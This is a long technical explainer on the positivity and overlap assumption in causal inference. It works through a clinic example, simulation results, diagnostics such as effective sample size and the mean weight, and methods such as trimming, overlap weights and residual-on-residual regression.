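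A different estimator can give valid confidence intervals even when the efficiency bound is infinite, though it doesn't restore the root-n rate. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, studies a doubly robust estimator, which corrects an outcome model's predictions with importance-weighted errors. Dorn caps the weights at a limit that rises with the sample size. Ordinary 95% intervals can then be valid if the fitted outcome and propensity models are accurate enough. In simulations with an infinite bound, the intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 records and 95.3% with 100,000. Their width may shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), in which case halving it takes 16 times as many records.

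### Near-violations in simulated survival data

Most of these results concern very large samples. Spreafico simulated smaller studies, with 50 to 1,000 patients who make repeated visits. At each visit, a patient's health affects their treatment, which affects their later health. The analysis fits a survival model to the data after inverse propensity weighting. Spreafico generated the data from models with known effects, so the errors can be measured.

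To create near-violations, Spreafico made it rare for patients in poor health to go untreated. Some patients, picked at random, always get treatment when their health is poor. The rest may or may not get it, and the fraction of patients in this group is the "support proportion". Positivity holds when the support proportion is 1, and is strictly violated for patients in poor health when it is 0.

The first set of simulations is modeled on a Swiss study of HIV treatment. Health is measured by the count of CD4 immune cells, and patients who start treatment stay on it. Spreafico generated 1,000 data sets for each scenario and tried several levels of weight truncation, which replaces the most extreme weights with less extreme ones. One scenario has 500 patients, a support proportion of 0.1 and a poor-health threshold of 400 cells per microliter. At the first visit, a patient just below the threshold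 has about a 5% chance of going untreated, compared with about 50% for a patient just above it. The table gives the estimates of treatment's immediate effect on the log odds of death, for which the true value is −1.5.

| Truncation percentiles | Mean estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.817 | −0.317 | 0.919 | 0.972 |
| 1st and 99th | −1.235 | 0.265 | 0.581 | 0.638 |
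| 5th and 95th | −0.269 | 1.231 | 0.466 | 1.316 |

Light truncation reduced the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by about a third. Heavier truncation reduced the variance further but biased the estimate toward no effect. The mean estimate under heavy truncation implied that treatment immediately cuts the odds of death by 24%, while the true figure is 78%. This is probably because untreated patients in poor health are rare and so have large weights. Shrinking those weights makes the untreated group look healthier than it would be if nobody got treatment.

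With 1,000 patients, the average survival curves were close to the true ones at a support proportion of 0.8 without truncation, and at 0.5 with light truncation. At low support proportions, errors persisted even in the largest samples. Some of this lasting bias probably comes from wrong weights, which more data would not fix. Spreafico describes the weight model as correctly specified, but it is a smooth curve in the cell count, while the true chance of treatment in the scenario above jumps from about 50% to 95% at the threshold.

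The second set of simulations used a generic biomarker and let patients stop and restart treatment. With 500 patients and a support proportion of 0.05, the untruncated estimate of the current treatment's cumulative effect at the last time point had a bias of only 0.013, but its standard error was 0.969, almost as large as the true effect of −0.987. Truncation at the 5th and 95th percentiles raised the bias to 0.168 and lowered the standard error to 0.660. In this scenario, that truncation level gave the smallest root mean squared error for every coefficient at every time point.

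Spreafico warns against heavy truncation, but the HIV simulations support that warning much more strongly than these do. Truncation can also change what an analysis estimates, so a smaller error on this measure isn't enough to decide which level to use. Spreafico recommends repeating the analysis at several levels to see how much the answer changes.

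## Why does adjusting for more covariates reduce overlap?

If the clinic had never recorded severity, an analyst would see that 40% of patients got drug B and would have no reason to think that anyone had no chance of getting it, so positivity would appear to hold. But the analyst would conclude that B raises the recovery rate by 20 points, when the true figure for mild patients is 10. Recording severity removes this bias, but it also reveals that a fifth of the patients could never have received B.

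As D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, a richer set of covariates is more likely to include all the confounders, but it also better predicts who gets the treatment, which reduces overlap. Leaving out a confounder only hides the lack of overlap. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness and Overlap* (2025) notes that when some confounders are unrecorded, no data can verify overlap with respect to all of them.

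Cai and colleagues warn that adjusting for some covariates introduces confounding instead of reducing it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions one such case, M-bias, which can arise when a covariate shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome.

Randomization avoids the trade-off because nothing measured beforehand predicts the result of a fair coin flip. Suppose instead that the doctors choose drugs for mild patients based on many small clues, such as appetite or sleep. Half of these patients still get B. Each clue is present in 55% of the patients on B and 45% of those on A, and the clues are independent within each group.

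| Clues recorded | Accuracy of the best possible guess at a patient's drug | Share of patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% |
| 25 | 69% | 93% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |

Each covariate alone barely predicts which drug a patient gets, but 400 together almost determine it. Positivity still holds, since no propensity reaches zero. Bounded overlap with a floor of 0.1 fails once there are eleven covariates, because a patient whose eleven covariates all favor the same drug has a propensity just above 0.9 for it, which leaves a probability just below 0.1 for the alternative.

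### A limit on how much the groups can differ

D'Amour and colleagues proved that bounded overlap, though defined patient by patient, also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ as a whole, and that this limit doesn't loosen as covariates are added.

To simplify the proof, suppose half the population gets the treatment. Let r be the frequency of a covariate profile among treated people divided by its frequency among untreated people. By Bayes' rule, r equals the odds of treatment for that profile. If propensities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, r stays between 1/9 and 9.

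The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart the two groups are. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the untreated group, and it is zero when the groups have identical covariates. Since r always averages 1 over that group, the divergence is just its variance. A quantity with mean 1 that must stay between 1/9 and 9 varies most when it takes only those two values, which gives a variance of

(1 − 1/9) × (9 − 1) = 7.11.

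In the 2017 version of the paper, D'Amour and colleagues give the cap for a general floor η as 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4. With η = 0.1, this is 1/0.09 − 4, or 7.11 again. The cap does not depend on the number of covariates, p, but the actual divergence grows with every covariate that adds information about the treatment. For the clinic's clues, the divergence is 0.04 with one clue and over 50 with a hundred.

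The cap also restricts averages. For any quantity computed from the covariates, the two group means can differ by at most √7.11, or 2.67, times that quantity's standard deviation within a group. If the p covariates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, it follows that the squared mean differences add up to at most 7.11. The average difference is therefore at most

2.67 / √p.

With 100 covariates, this is 0.27 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is 0.027. A few covariates may still differ a lot between the groups, but only if nearly all the others are balanced. An analyst who assumes bounded overlap with thousands of independent covariates is assuming that the groups are almost as similar, on average, as randomization would have made them, which is a strong assumption when doctors chose the treatments deliberately.

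The limit on the average difference in means is looser when covariates are correlated. A hundred copies of the same blood test carry no more information than one, so their average difference can still be as large as 2.67. D'Amour and colleagues show that the limit shrinks towards zero as covariates are added, unless a few underlying factors account for nearly all the variation in the covariates. This result is about the population, so a larger sample wouldn't change it.

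Exceeding any of these limits means that bounded overlap fails, but it can also fail when all of them are met. In the clinic example, propensities can fall below the floor of 0.1 with 11 clues, but the clinic doesn't exceed the chi-squared cap until 53 clues or the limit on mean differences until 177. A single covariate can also break bounded overlap. If it is normally distributed in both groups but with different means, propensities get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 in the tails, even though positivity holds everywhere.

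### When the treatment is easy to predict

The best possible classifier predicts whichever treatment is more likely for each person. If every propensity is in the range from η to 1 − η, its prediction is correct with probability at most 1 − η. When η is 0.1, no classifier can be more than 90% accurate, however many covariates it uses.

The same reasoning limits how much of the population trimming can keep. Trimming drops people with extreme propensities, so the estimate describes only the people who remain. Suppose a classifier predicts treatment incorrectly for 2% of the population. Among people with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, any classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time. If these people make up a share s of the population, then 0.1 × s ≤ 0.02, so s is at most 20%. Trimming to that range therefore discards at least four fifths of the population. The loss can be larger, and with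 the clinic's 400 clues it is about 93%.

### Smaller adjustment sets and their price

Overlap can hold even with many covariates if treatment depends on them only through a simple summary. In a sparse model, a few covariates determine the propensity, and the rest add nothing once those are known. In a latent-factor model, treatment depends on an unobserved trait that the covariates reflect. If the propensity given the trait always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so does the propensity given the covariates, because it is an average of the propensities given the trait.

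Assuming that only five of 1,000 covariates influence treatment means assuming that none of the other 995 is a confounder once the analyst has adjusted for those five. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this may not be plausible. An analyst who collected 1,000 covariates for fear of missing a confounder would have particular reason to doubt it.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's propensity score doesn't improve overlap, even though it replaces all the covariates with one number. It is a balancing score, a summary that keeps all the information the covariates contain about treatment, so a patient with a 0.99 probability of treatment given 400 covariates still has a 0.99 probability given the score.

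A prognostic score instead keeps the information in the covariates that predicts the outcome. Suppose only three of the 400 clues affect recovery. Adjusting for those three would be enough, and propensities given the three range only from 0.35 to 0.65. But the analyst has to know which three matter, and omitting one would bias the estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* argues that modeling outcomes therefore becomes more important with many covariates, contrary to the view that analysts should design a study using only the treatment and covariates.

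If the day of the week affects which drug a doctor picks but has no other connection to recovery, adjusting for it reduces overlap without removing any confounding. *Deconfounding Scores* (D'Amour and Franks, 2021) describes dropping such variables as a long-standing best practice. But if the day is connected to recovery in another way, perhaps because sicker patients come in on Mondays, dropping it leaves confounding in place.

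### Deconfounding scores

Balancing and prognostic scores are two extremes of a wider class that D'Amour and Franks call deconfounding scores. A deconfounding score is any summary of the covariates that gives the same average effect as adjusting for all of them. The information it discards may still predict treatment or the outcome among people with the same score, as long as the two sets of predictions are not correlated in a way that biases the average.

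Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, measure poor overlap by the chi-squared divergence plus one, which is closely tied to the efficiency bound. They prove that no summary of the covariates has worse overlap than the full set. The improvement equals the average variance of r among people with the same value of the summary, so overlap improves when the summary discards information about treatment. A constant summary would give perfect overlap but remove no confounding, so the summary must also satisfy the deconfounding condition.

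Clivio and colleagues then study a case with normally distributed covariates, where treatment and outcome each depend on one weighted sum of them. Within a family of weighted-sum scores that runs from the balancing score to the prognostic score, the prognostic score has the best overlap, as D'Amour and Franks had conjectured, and the balancing score has the worst.

In practice, analysts have to estimate these scores. Clivio and colleagues simulated 500 people with 1,000 covariates, 20 of which mattered, and a treatment with no effect. They fitted each model either with variable selection, which suits this setting, or without it. The table gives the root mean squared error of the weighted estimate of the effect on treated people, in the scenario where overlap was poor and the covariates were strongly linked to the outcome. The "intermediate" score lies midway between the other two.

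| Well-specified models | All covariates | Balancing score | Intermediate score | Prognostic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and propensity | 3.59 | 2.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Outcome only | 5.24 | 4.57 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| Propensity only | 3.59 | 2.46 | 3.27 | 4.46 |
| Neither | 5.24 | 4.57 | 3.38 | 4.46 |

The prognostic score did very well when the outcome model suited the data, but worse than using all the covariates when only the propensity model suited the data. These results don't directly confirm the theory, which concerns variance. Clivio and colleagues report that bias dominated the errors, and that estimates based on the scores varied somewhat more than those based on all the covariates.

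### Text as a covariate

Text is an extreme case, because a document can supply thousands of covariates. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) considers how the politeness of an email affects the time it takes to get a reply. The full text determines whether the email is polite, so adjusting for all of it to control for a possible confounder, such as topic, makes every propensity exactly 0 or 1.

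Gui and Veitch replace each email with two predictions of its reply time, one if it were polite and one if it were rude. These predictions keep the information that matters for replies and can leave enough uncertainty about tone for overlap to hold. The method assumes that some parts of the text depend on tone alone, and it estimates only the effect of tone through those parts, with the rest of the email held fixed.

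Overlap can also look poor when it is good. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, with good overlap by construction. They fitted propensities to many noisy stand-ins for that confounder. Many fitted values were close to 0 or 1, and the share of extreme values rose with the number of stand-ins. By the averaging argument for latent factors, the true propensities given the stand-ins can't be that extreme, so the extreme values are errors in the fitted model. Unlike the problem in the clinic with 400 clues, this one would shrink with enough data or a better model.

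Zhang and Cai's remedy is to train a model to select a small number of words. The training penalizes long selections and any association that remains between treatment and outcome after the model uses the selected words to predict both. Under their assumptions, a remaining association shows the selection is inadequate, but its absence doesn't prove the selection is adequate.

Zhang and Cai tested the method on intensive-care patients with sepsis, asking whether intravenous fluids affect readmission. With 40 structured variables such as age and lab results, 8% of fitted propensities fell outside the range from 0.03 to 0.97. Adding the doctors' notes raised this to 24%, and the weighted estimate implied that fluids raise the readmission rate by an implausible 74 percentage points. With word selection, no propensities fell outside the range and the estimate was 2 points. Nobody knows the true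 effect, so they treat this result as evidence of stability rather than accuracy.

They also ran simulations with known effects, based on real notes. Selecting words with both penalties cut the weighted estimator's average error to 0.70, from 1.24 for the same model without the penalties. Its 95% confidence intervals still contained the true effect only 76% of the time, up from 51%. In another simulation, where the confounding information was spread through the whole document, selecting words produced more bias than using all of them.

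## How can an analyst detect poor overlap?

With one covariate, an analyst can count how many severe patients got drug B. With more covariates, counting soon becomes impractical. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) gives the example of a study of a social benefit that adjusts for seven characteristics, such as income and age group. These define 4,320 kinds of people, so a sample would need at least 8,640 people to include each kind both with and without the benefit. Analysts therefore use checks that summarize overlap in a plot or a few numbers.

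### Propensity plots

Analysts commonly start by estimating every patient's propensity for B and plotting separate histograms for patients who took B and patients who took A. A range of propensities that contains only one group suggests poor overlap. In the clinic, every patient on B has a propensity of 0.5, while a third of those on A have a propensity of 0.

Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, gives an example of good overlap in data on 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit. The fitted propensities for quitting run from 0.044 to 0.759, and the curves for quitters and non-quitters nearly coincide. Karim recommends publishing a plot of these curves, the share of people outside a range chosen in advance, and the rule for handling them. Here the range was 0.025 to 0.975, and nobody fell outside it.

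An analyst can summarize the plot with one number, the fraction of area that the two histograms share, which is two thirds in the clinic. In *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods*, Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap of the two propensity distributions in simulations. Almost all the methods they compared did poorly when overlap was low.

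A small group of patients is easy to overlook in a propensity plot. If the doctors gave B to 2% of severe patients, about 4 of the 404 patients on B would have a propensity of 0.02, and their bar would hold only 1% of the patients on B. The plot also depends on the model used to estimate the propensities. True propensities strictly between 0 and 1 would establish positivity, but Karim warns that a plot of fitted ones can't show that every region of the covariates contains both treatment groups. A plot that shows poor overlap doesn't prove that a treatment was impossible either, since chance or an overfitted model can produce the same pattern.

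### Large weights and effective sample size

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of them severe, and the director wants to evaluate giving B to everyone. Every patient who received A gets a weight of 0. The table compares typical samples under two behavior policies.

| | 2% of severe patients get B | No severe patient gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a weight of 2 | 400 | 400 |
| Patients with a weight of 50 | 4 | 0 |
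| Largest weight | 50 | 2 |
| Effective sample size | 86 | 400 |
| Mean weight over all 1,000 patients | 1 | 0.8 |

The largest weight is the easiest of these to check. In the middle column, the four severe patients on B carry 20% of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on their outcomes.

Effective sample size measures this dependence across all the weights. If outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², a plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m, while a weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)². The two are equal when

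m = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the effective sample size. In the middle column, it is

(400 × 2 + 4 × 50)² / (400 × 2² + 4 × 50²) = 1,000² / 11,600 ≈ 86.

The 404 patients on B therefore provide about as much precision as 86 equally weighted ones. Computing this measure separately for each type of weight can also help locate a problem. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) did this in an analysis of statins with several years of follow-up and found that most of the loss came from the weights that correct for removing patients once they stop following the strategy under study.

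However, both measures improve in the last column, where overlap is worse. Without the four severe patients, the largest weight is 2 and the effective sample size is 800² / 1,600 = 400, the highest possible value for 400 patients. Only patients who took B have weights above zero, so a group in which nobody took it has no effect on either measure. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describes the same pattern. When a group goes from a few treated patients to none, the variance of the estimate can fall while its bias grows rapidly.

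It also helps to look at the people who did not get the treatment. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* weighted episodes of care by the inverse of the probability that doctors measured a given biomarker. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, 626 episodes had a fitted probability of measurement below 0.01, and doctors had measured BNP in only three of them, even though the effective sample size was a seemingly tolerable 645 out of 1,767. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive tests from 9.3% to 10.9%, and capping the extreme weights then lowered it to 8.5%.

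*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) reports an even more misleading case, in which one group had a 90% chance of selection and another had 1%. The effective sample size was 93.5% of the actual one, yet after weighting, the groups still differed by 2.2 standard deviations, 22 times the paper's tolerance. The paper's suggested threshold for abandoning weighting, an effective sample size below 50% of the actual one, would not have flagged this case.

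Hofstede tested a variant that compares the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance a randomized experiment would give. In simulations of 500 people, about half of them treated, Hofstede moved the two groups' covariates steadily apart. The measure fell at first, as it should when overlap gets worse. But once the group means were more than about 2 units apart, the version for the plain weighted estimator began to rise, and beyond 7 units it equaled the full sample size. At that distance, everyone was almost certain to get the treatment they got, so every weight was about 1. Hofstede recommends reporting the measure to convey uncertainty, but not using it as a pass/fail test.

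### The mean weight

The mean weight reveals the gap that effective sample size misses. When no severe patient gets B, it falls short of 1 by 0.2, the share of patients for whom the director's policy prescribes an unsupported action. Sachdeva and colleagues prove the general identity in their Theorem 2:

expected mean weight + support divergence = 1,

where support divergence is the average probability that the target policy assigns to unsupported actions. To see why, note that each action occurs with frequency b and has weight π / b, so it contributes b × π / b = π to the average. Summing over the actions that the behavior policy could take gives the target policy's total probability for those actions. Whatever is missing from 1 belongs to the others.

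The calculation needs only the propensity of each recorded action, which a system can log. Sachdeva and colleagues checked the identity on logs with different amounts of missing support, and the sum approached 1 as the logs grew.

Small propensities make the mean weight noisy. With 1,000 records and no nonzero propensity below 0.5, a bound that Sachdeva and colleagues use puts the mean weight within 0.1 of its expected value at least 98% of the time. If the smallest nonzero propensity is 0.01, the same guarantee requires 2.5 million records. The bound is conservative, but noise is still a problem in the clinic. If 2% of severe patients get B, the mean weight from 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.10, so a value of 0.8 would not prove that B is unsupported.

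Analysts have to compute the mean before self-normalizing, because self-normalizing forces the weights to average 1. According to Hofstede, the most common check aimed specifically at positivity uses "stabilized" weights, which multiply each patient's inverse propensity by the overall share of patients who got the same drug. Their mean should also be close to 1. In the clinic, the mean is 0.92 for all patients together, but 1 for patients on A and 0.8 for patients on B, so computing it separately for each drug gives a clearer warning.

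### When fitted propensities mislead

The identity holds for the true propensities, which analysts of medical records almost never know. If the clinic's analyst leaves out severity, the fitted propensity for B is 0.4 for everyone. The 400 patients on B each get a weight of 2.5, the mean weight is exactly 1, and the effective sample size is still 400.

A propensity model can hide poor overlap even when it includes the right covariates. Suppose another clinic has 250 patients in each of four groups, defined by whether they are old and whether their illness is severe. Half the patients in three of the groups get B, but none of the old patients with severe illness do. A logistic regression with one term for age and one for severity can't represent this exception. It gives those patients a propensity of 0.14, which looks unremarkable on a plot. The mean weight is 0.90, whereas the true propensities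 would give 0.75. Adding an interaction between age and severity would fix this model, but with dozens of covariates there are too many possible interactions to include them all.

Very flexible models can make the opposite mistake and suggest poor overlap where overlap is good. A model that memorizes which drug each patient took will produce propensities of 0 and 1 even if the doctors chose the drug by flipping a coin. Zhang and Cai found a milder case, with extreme fitted values despite good overlap. Analysts can guard against this by refitting the models on different parts of the data. Karim did this for the smoking study, including 101 runs of one procedure, and every fitted propensity stayed within the chosen range.

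Extreme propensity estimates from a flexible model are sometimes accurate. In *Understanding and Diagnosing the Potential for Bias when using Machine Learning Methods*, Bahamyirou, Blais and colleagues simulated a treatment with true propensities as low as 0.00003. A combination of several models, some of them flexible, produced weights closer to the true ones than a simple logistic regression did, and more of the combination's weights were large. The effect estimates were nevertheless worse with the combination. With 1,000 patients and a deliberately oversimplified outcome model, the 95% confidence intervals of a doubly robust estimator contained the true effect in 99% of data sets with the simple regression, but in only 47% with the combination.

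### Searching for subgroups

An analyst can search for gaps directly with a regression tree. The tree splits the patients at the covariate value that best separates those on B from those on A, then splits the resulting groups in the same way. The analyst lists the final groups in which almost everyone or almost no one got B. For the clinic with four groups, a tree that split on both age and severity would show that 0 of the 250 old, severe patients got B.

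Hofstede recommends PoRT, an algorithm of this kind published by Danelian and colleagues in 2023, for finding severe violations that effective sample size misses. PoRT describes each problem group by its covariates, so a doctor can judge whether a rule explains the gap. It works only for treatments with distinct categories. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Schnitzer and Talbot, 2026) extends tree-based checks to mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. The form of positivity required there depends on which part the analyst wants to estimate.

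The analyst has to choose the smallest group size to report. With a minimum of 5% of the sample, the search will miss a gap that affects 4% of patients, but with a very low minimum, it will find gaps that are due to chance. If every patient has a 10% chance of getting B, a group of 20 will have nobody on B about 12% of the time, so a search through 50 such groups would find about six with nobody on B.

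Hofstede also suggests a geometric check from King and Zeng (2006), which tests whether a patient lies outside the smallest convex region containing everyone who got the other treatment. The check finds patients at the edges of the data, but not gaps in the middle, such as a missing age band between two well-covered ones.

### The parametric bootstrap

None of these checks estimates how much bias poor overlap causes. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, present a simulation method for this, the parametric bootstrap. Porter gives the steps:

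1. Fit a propensity model and an outcome model to the real data, and treat both as if they were true. The outcome model then implies a known effect.
2. Create many artificial data sets of the original size. Resample the patients' covariates, then use the two models to draw a treatment and an outcome for each patient.
3. Apply the estimator to each artificial data set and average the results. The difference between this average and the known effect is the estimated bias.

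The fitted models are correct in the artificial data, so the estimated bias comes mainly from sparse treatment and any limits placed on the weights, which makes it optimistic. Porter suggests treating the bias estimate as a warning sign if it is as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the study's conclusion, but warns against using it to correct the study's estimate.

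In one of Porter's simulations, the true effect was 1 and propensities ranged from 0.001 to 1. With 1,000 patients per data set, the weighted estimator had an average bias of 0.54. Porter ran the bootstrap on ten of the data sets, and its bias estimates averaged 0.42. In all ten, the estimated bias was larger than the standard error. Restricting the fitted propensities to between 0.025 and 0.975 cut the variance from 0.69 to 0.09 but doubled the bias to 1.08, which the bootstrap estimated at 1.04. The bootstrap did much worse when the propensity model left out an important confounder that caused much of the sparsity. Without limits on the propensities, its average estimate was then only 0.13, because the artificial data had better overlap than the original data.

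The method can warn of bias in the original clinic, but it can't measure it. Suppose the outcome model is the earlier regression that predicts a recovery rate of 0.4 for severe patients on B. The known recovery rate if everyone got B is then 0.64. No severe patient gets B in the artificial data, so the plain weighted estimates average 0.56 and the estimated bias is −0.08, almost three times the standard error with 1,000 patients. But the true bias is −0.2u, which could be anything from 0 to −0.2, and the −0.08 estimate depends entirely on the regression's prediction of u.

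If the director used the regression as the estimator, the bootstrap would show no bias, since the same regression generated the artificial outcomes. Porter therefore recommends applying the bootstrap to the weighted estimator as well as to the analyst's preferred estimator, because weighting can't extrapolate from an outcome model.

Bahamyirou and colleagues adapted the method to test whether a flexible propensity model is making a doubly robust estimate unstable. They keep each resampled patient's actual treatment and simulate only the outcome. This preserves the real relationship between covariates and treatment, which a fitted propensity model might distort.

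### How often researchers check

Methods papers usually state the positivity assumption. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of research on applying effect estimates from one population to another, found that 40 of 44 methods papers stated it.

Applied studies often don't report checking for positivity violations. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of intensive-care treatments that can change over time. Of these, 54 (68%) neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for violations, 5 mentioned it without reporting a check, and 20 (25%) reported some check. Eleven of those 20 never named the assumption, so counting mentions alone would understate how often researchers check. Studies that used reinforcement learning omitted the causal assumptions more often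 than the others did.

The review covers papers published up to 2023, and there is little sign that practice has changed much since. In 2026, Hofstede still described positivity violations as common and often undetected or unreported. Hofstede's sources include *Use and reporting of inverse-probability-of-treatment weighting* (Bettega, Mendelson and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of weighting in medical studies that compare more than two treatments.

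## What question is being answered after trimming, reweighting or clipping?

Suppose the clinic's doctors give drug B to one severe patient in fifty, and only 10% of severe patients recover on it, compared with 30% on A. Positivity now holds. The average effect of giving everyone B instead of A is

0.8 × (0.7 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.04.

B raises the recovery rate by 10 points for mild patients and lowers it by 20 points for severe patients. Each severe patient on B has a weight of 50, so an analyst may want to drop severe patients or shrink the largest weights. The table shows the estimates that several common methods would produce with unlimited data.

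| Method | Reported effect of B | Population it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse propensity weighting | 0.040 | All patients |
| Trimming propensities below 0.1 | 0.100 | Mild patients |
| Overlap weights | 0.094 | A mixture of 98% mild and 2% severe patients |
| Residual-on-residual regression | 0.094 | The same mixture |
| Clipping weights at 10 | 0.024 | None in particular |

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis estimates, defined for a specific population and intervention. The methods give different results here because their estimands differ, so more data would not remove the difference.

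### Trimming

Before 2009, researchers who dropped patients with extreme propensities often chose the cutoffs informally. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), Crump, Hotz and colleagues worked out which subsample gives the most precise estimate.

Let e be a patient's propensity for B, and suppose outcomes are equally variable in every group. A patient's contribution to the variance is then proportional to

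k = 1/e + 1/(1 − e) = 1 / (e(1 − e)),

which is 4 for mild patients and 51 for severe ones. The variance of the estimated effect is proportional to the average k among the patients kept, divided by the share of patients kept. Dropping patients with a high k lowers the average but also shrinks the sample. It pays to drop a small group only if its k is more than twice the average among those kept. The best subsample therefore contains everyone whose propensity is between some cutoff α and 1 − α.

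For the whole clinic, the average k is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 51 = 13.4. For mild patients alone, the corresponding figure is 4 / 0.8 = 5, so the rule drops the severe patients. Crump and colleagues found that keeping only units with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 approximates the best rule well for a wide range of distributions. *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) extends the method to more than two treatments.

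The title of an earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), makes the drawback plain, and its subtitle describes the method as "changing the estimand". With 10,000 patients and the clinic's actual recovery rates, trimming lowers the standard error only from about 0.013 to 0.011, but it moves the answer from 0.04 to 0.10. D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming changes the estimand unless the analyst assumes something more about the effects, such as that they are the same for everyone.

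The 0.1 rule can also increase the variance it is meant to reduce. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) gives an example with two groups that differ moderately on one covariate, where one group is 20 times the size of the other. Most propensities are then close to 0 or 1, and the rule discards so many people that it raises the variance by a third.

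Results can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Li and colleagues compared the yearly health spending of White and Hispanic adults in the United States after adjusting for 29 characteristics. The comparison is descriptive because nobody assigns ethnicity, but the weighting works the same way. The table shows the gap they estimated, in dollars, when they discarded people with extreme propensities and when they moved those propensities to the nearest cutoff.

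| Range of propensities | Discard people outside it | Move propensities to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no change) | 512 | 512 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 446 | 510 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 1,247 | 1,012 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,166 | 1,347 |

### Overlap weights

Li and colleagues propose a method that needs no cutoff. It weights each patient by the probability of getting the other treatment, which is 1 − e for patients on B and e for patients on A. Each kind of patient then counts in proportion to e(1 − e), which is highest at a propensity of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

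In a clinic with 1,000 patients, the four severe patients on B get a weight of 0.98 each, and the 196 on A get 0.02 each. Both groups have a total weight of 3.92. The mild patients have a total weight of 200 on each drug. The estimated effect is therefore

(200 × 0.10 + 3.92 × (−0.20)) / 203.92 = 0.094.

Severe patients are 20% of the clinic but only 2% of this weighted population. If the doctors never gave them B, their weight would be zero, and the method would leave them out without warning.

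Overlap weights cannot exceed 1, so no patient can dominate the estimate because of a tiny propensity. Li and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are equally variable, these weights give the lowest large-sample variance of any weights that make the two groups' covariates match. If the propensities come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups also have exactly equal means on every covariate in the model. However, the population the estimate describes depends on the data. When a treatment is rare for everyone, all the treated people have weights close to 1, and the method estimates roughly the effect among them.

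Changing the population doesn't always change the answer much. Li and colleagues reanalyzed data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. With inverse propensity weighting, they estimated that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.9 percentage points (standard error 2.5). With overlap weights, the estimate was 6.5 points (standard error 1.3). But in a comparison of health spending between White and Asian adults, overlap weights reduced the estimated gap from $2,458 to $1,302. Inverse propensity weighting had assigned almost a third of the Asian group's total weight to one woman with a very high body mass index.

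### Regression on residuals

Some regressions reweight the population in the same way, although the analyst never computes a weight. Residual-on-residual regression predicts each patient's outcome and treatment separately, using only the covariates. It then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and fits a straight line to the outcome residuals against the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

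In *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data*, Naimi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this method by simulating 10,000 data sets of 500 people at each of five levels of overlap. The table compares the best and worst levels.

| | Best overlap | Worst overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with propensities outside 0.05 to 0.95 | 1.8% | 29.9% |
| Average largest inverse propensity weight | About 15 | 105 |
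| Root mean squared error, residual-on-residual regression | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Root mean squared error, doubly robust estimator | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 94% of the time at every level. But the true effect was 0.5 for every simulated person, and when the effect is constant, any weighted average of individual effects equals the overall average. The simulation could therefore show that the regression is precise, but it could not reveal any error from averaging over the wrong population, as Naimi and colleagues acknowledge.

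When effects vary, the slope depends most on groups whose treatment is hardest to predict. Among mild patients, the treatment residuals are 0.5 and −0.5, so their variance is 0.25. Almost all severe patients have a residual of −0.02, and the variance in that group is 0.0196. In general, the treatment variance within a group is e(1 − e), so the regression estimates the same quantity as overlap weights, which is 0.094 in the clinic. With 10,000 patients, the slope's standard error would be about 0.010, and its confidence interval would almost never include the true average effect of 0.04.

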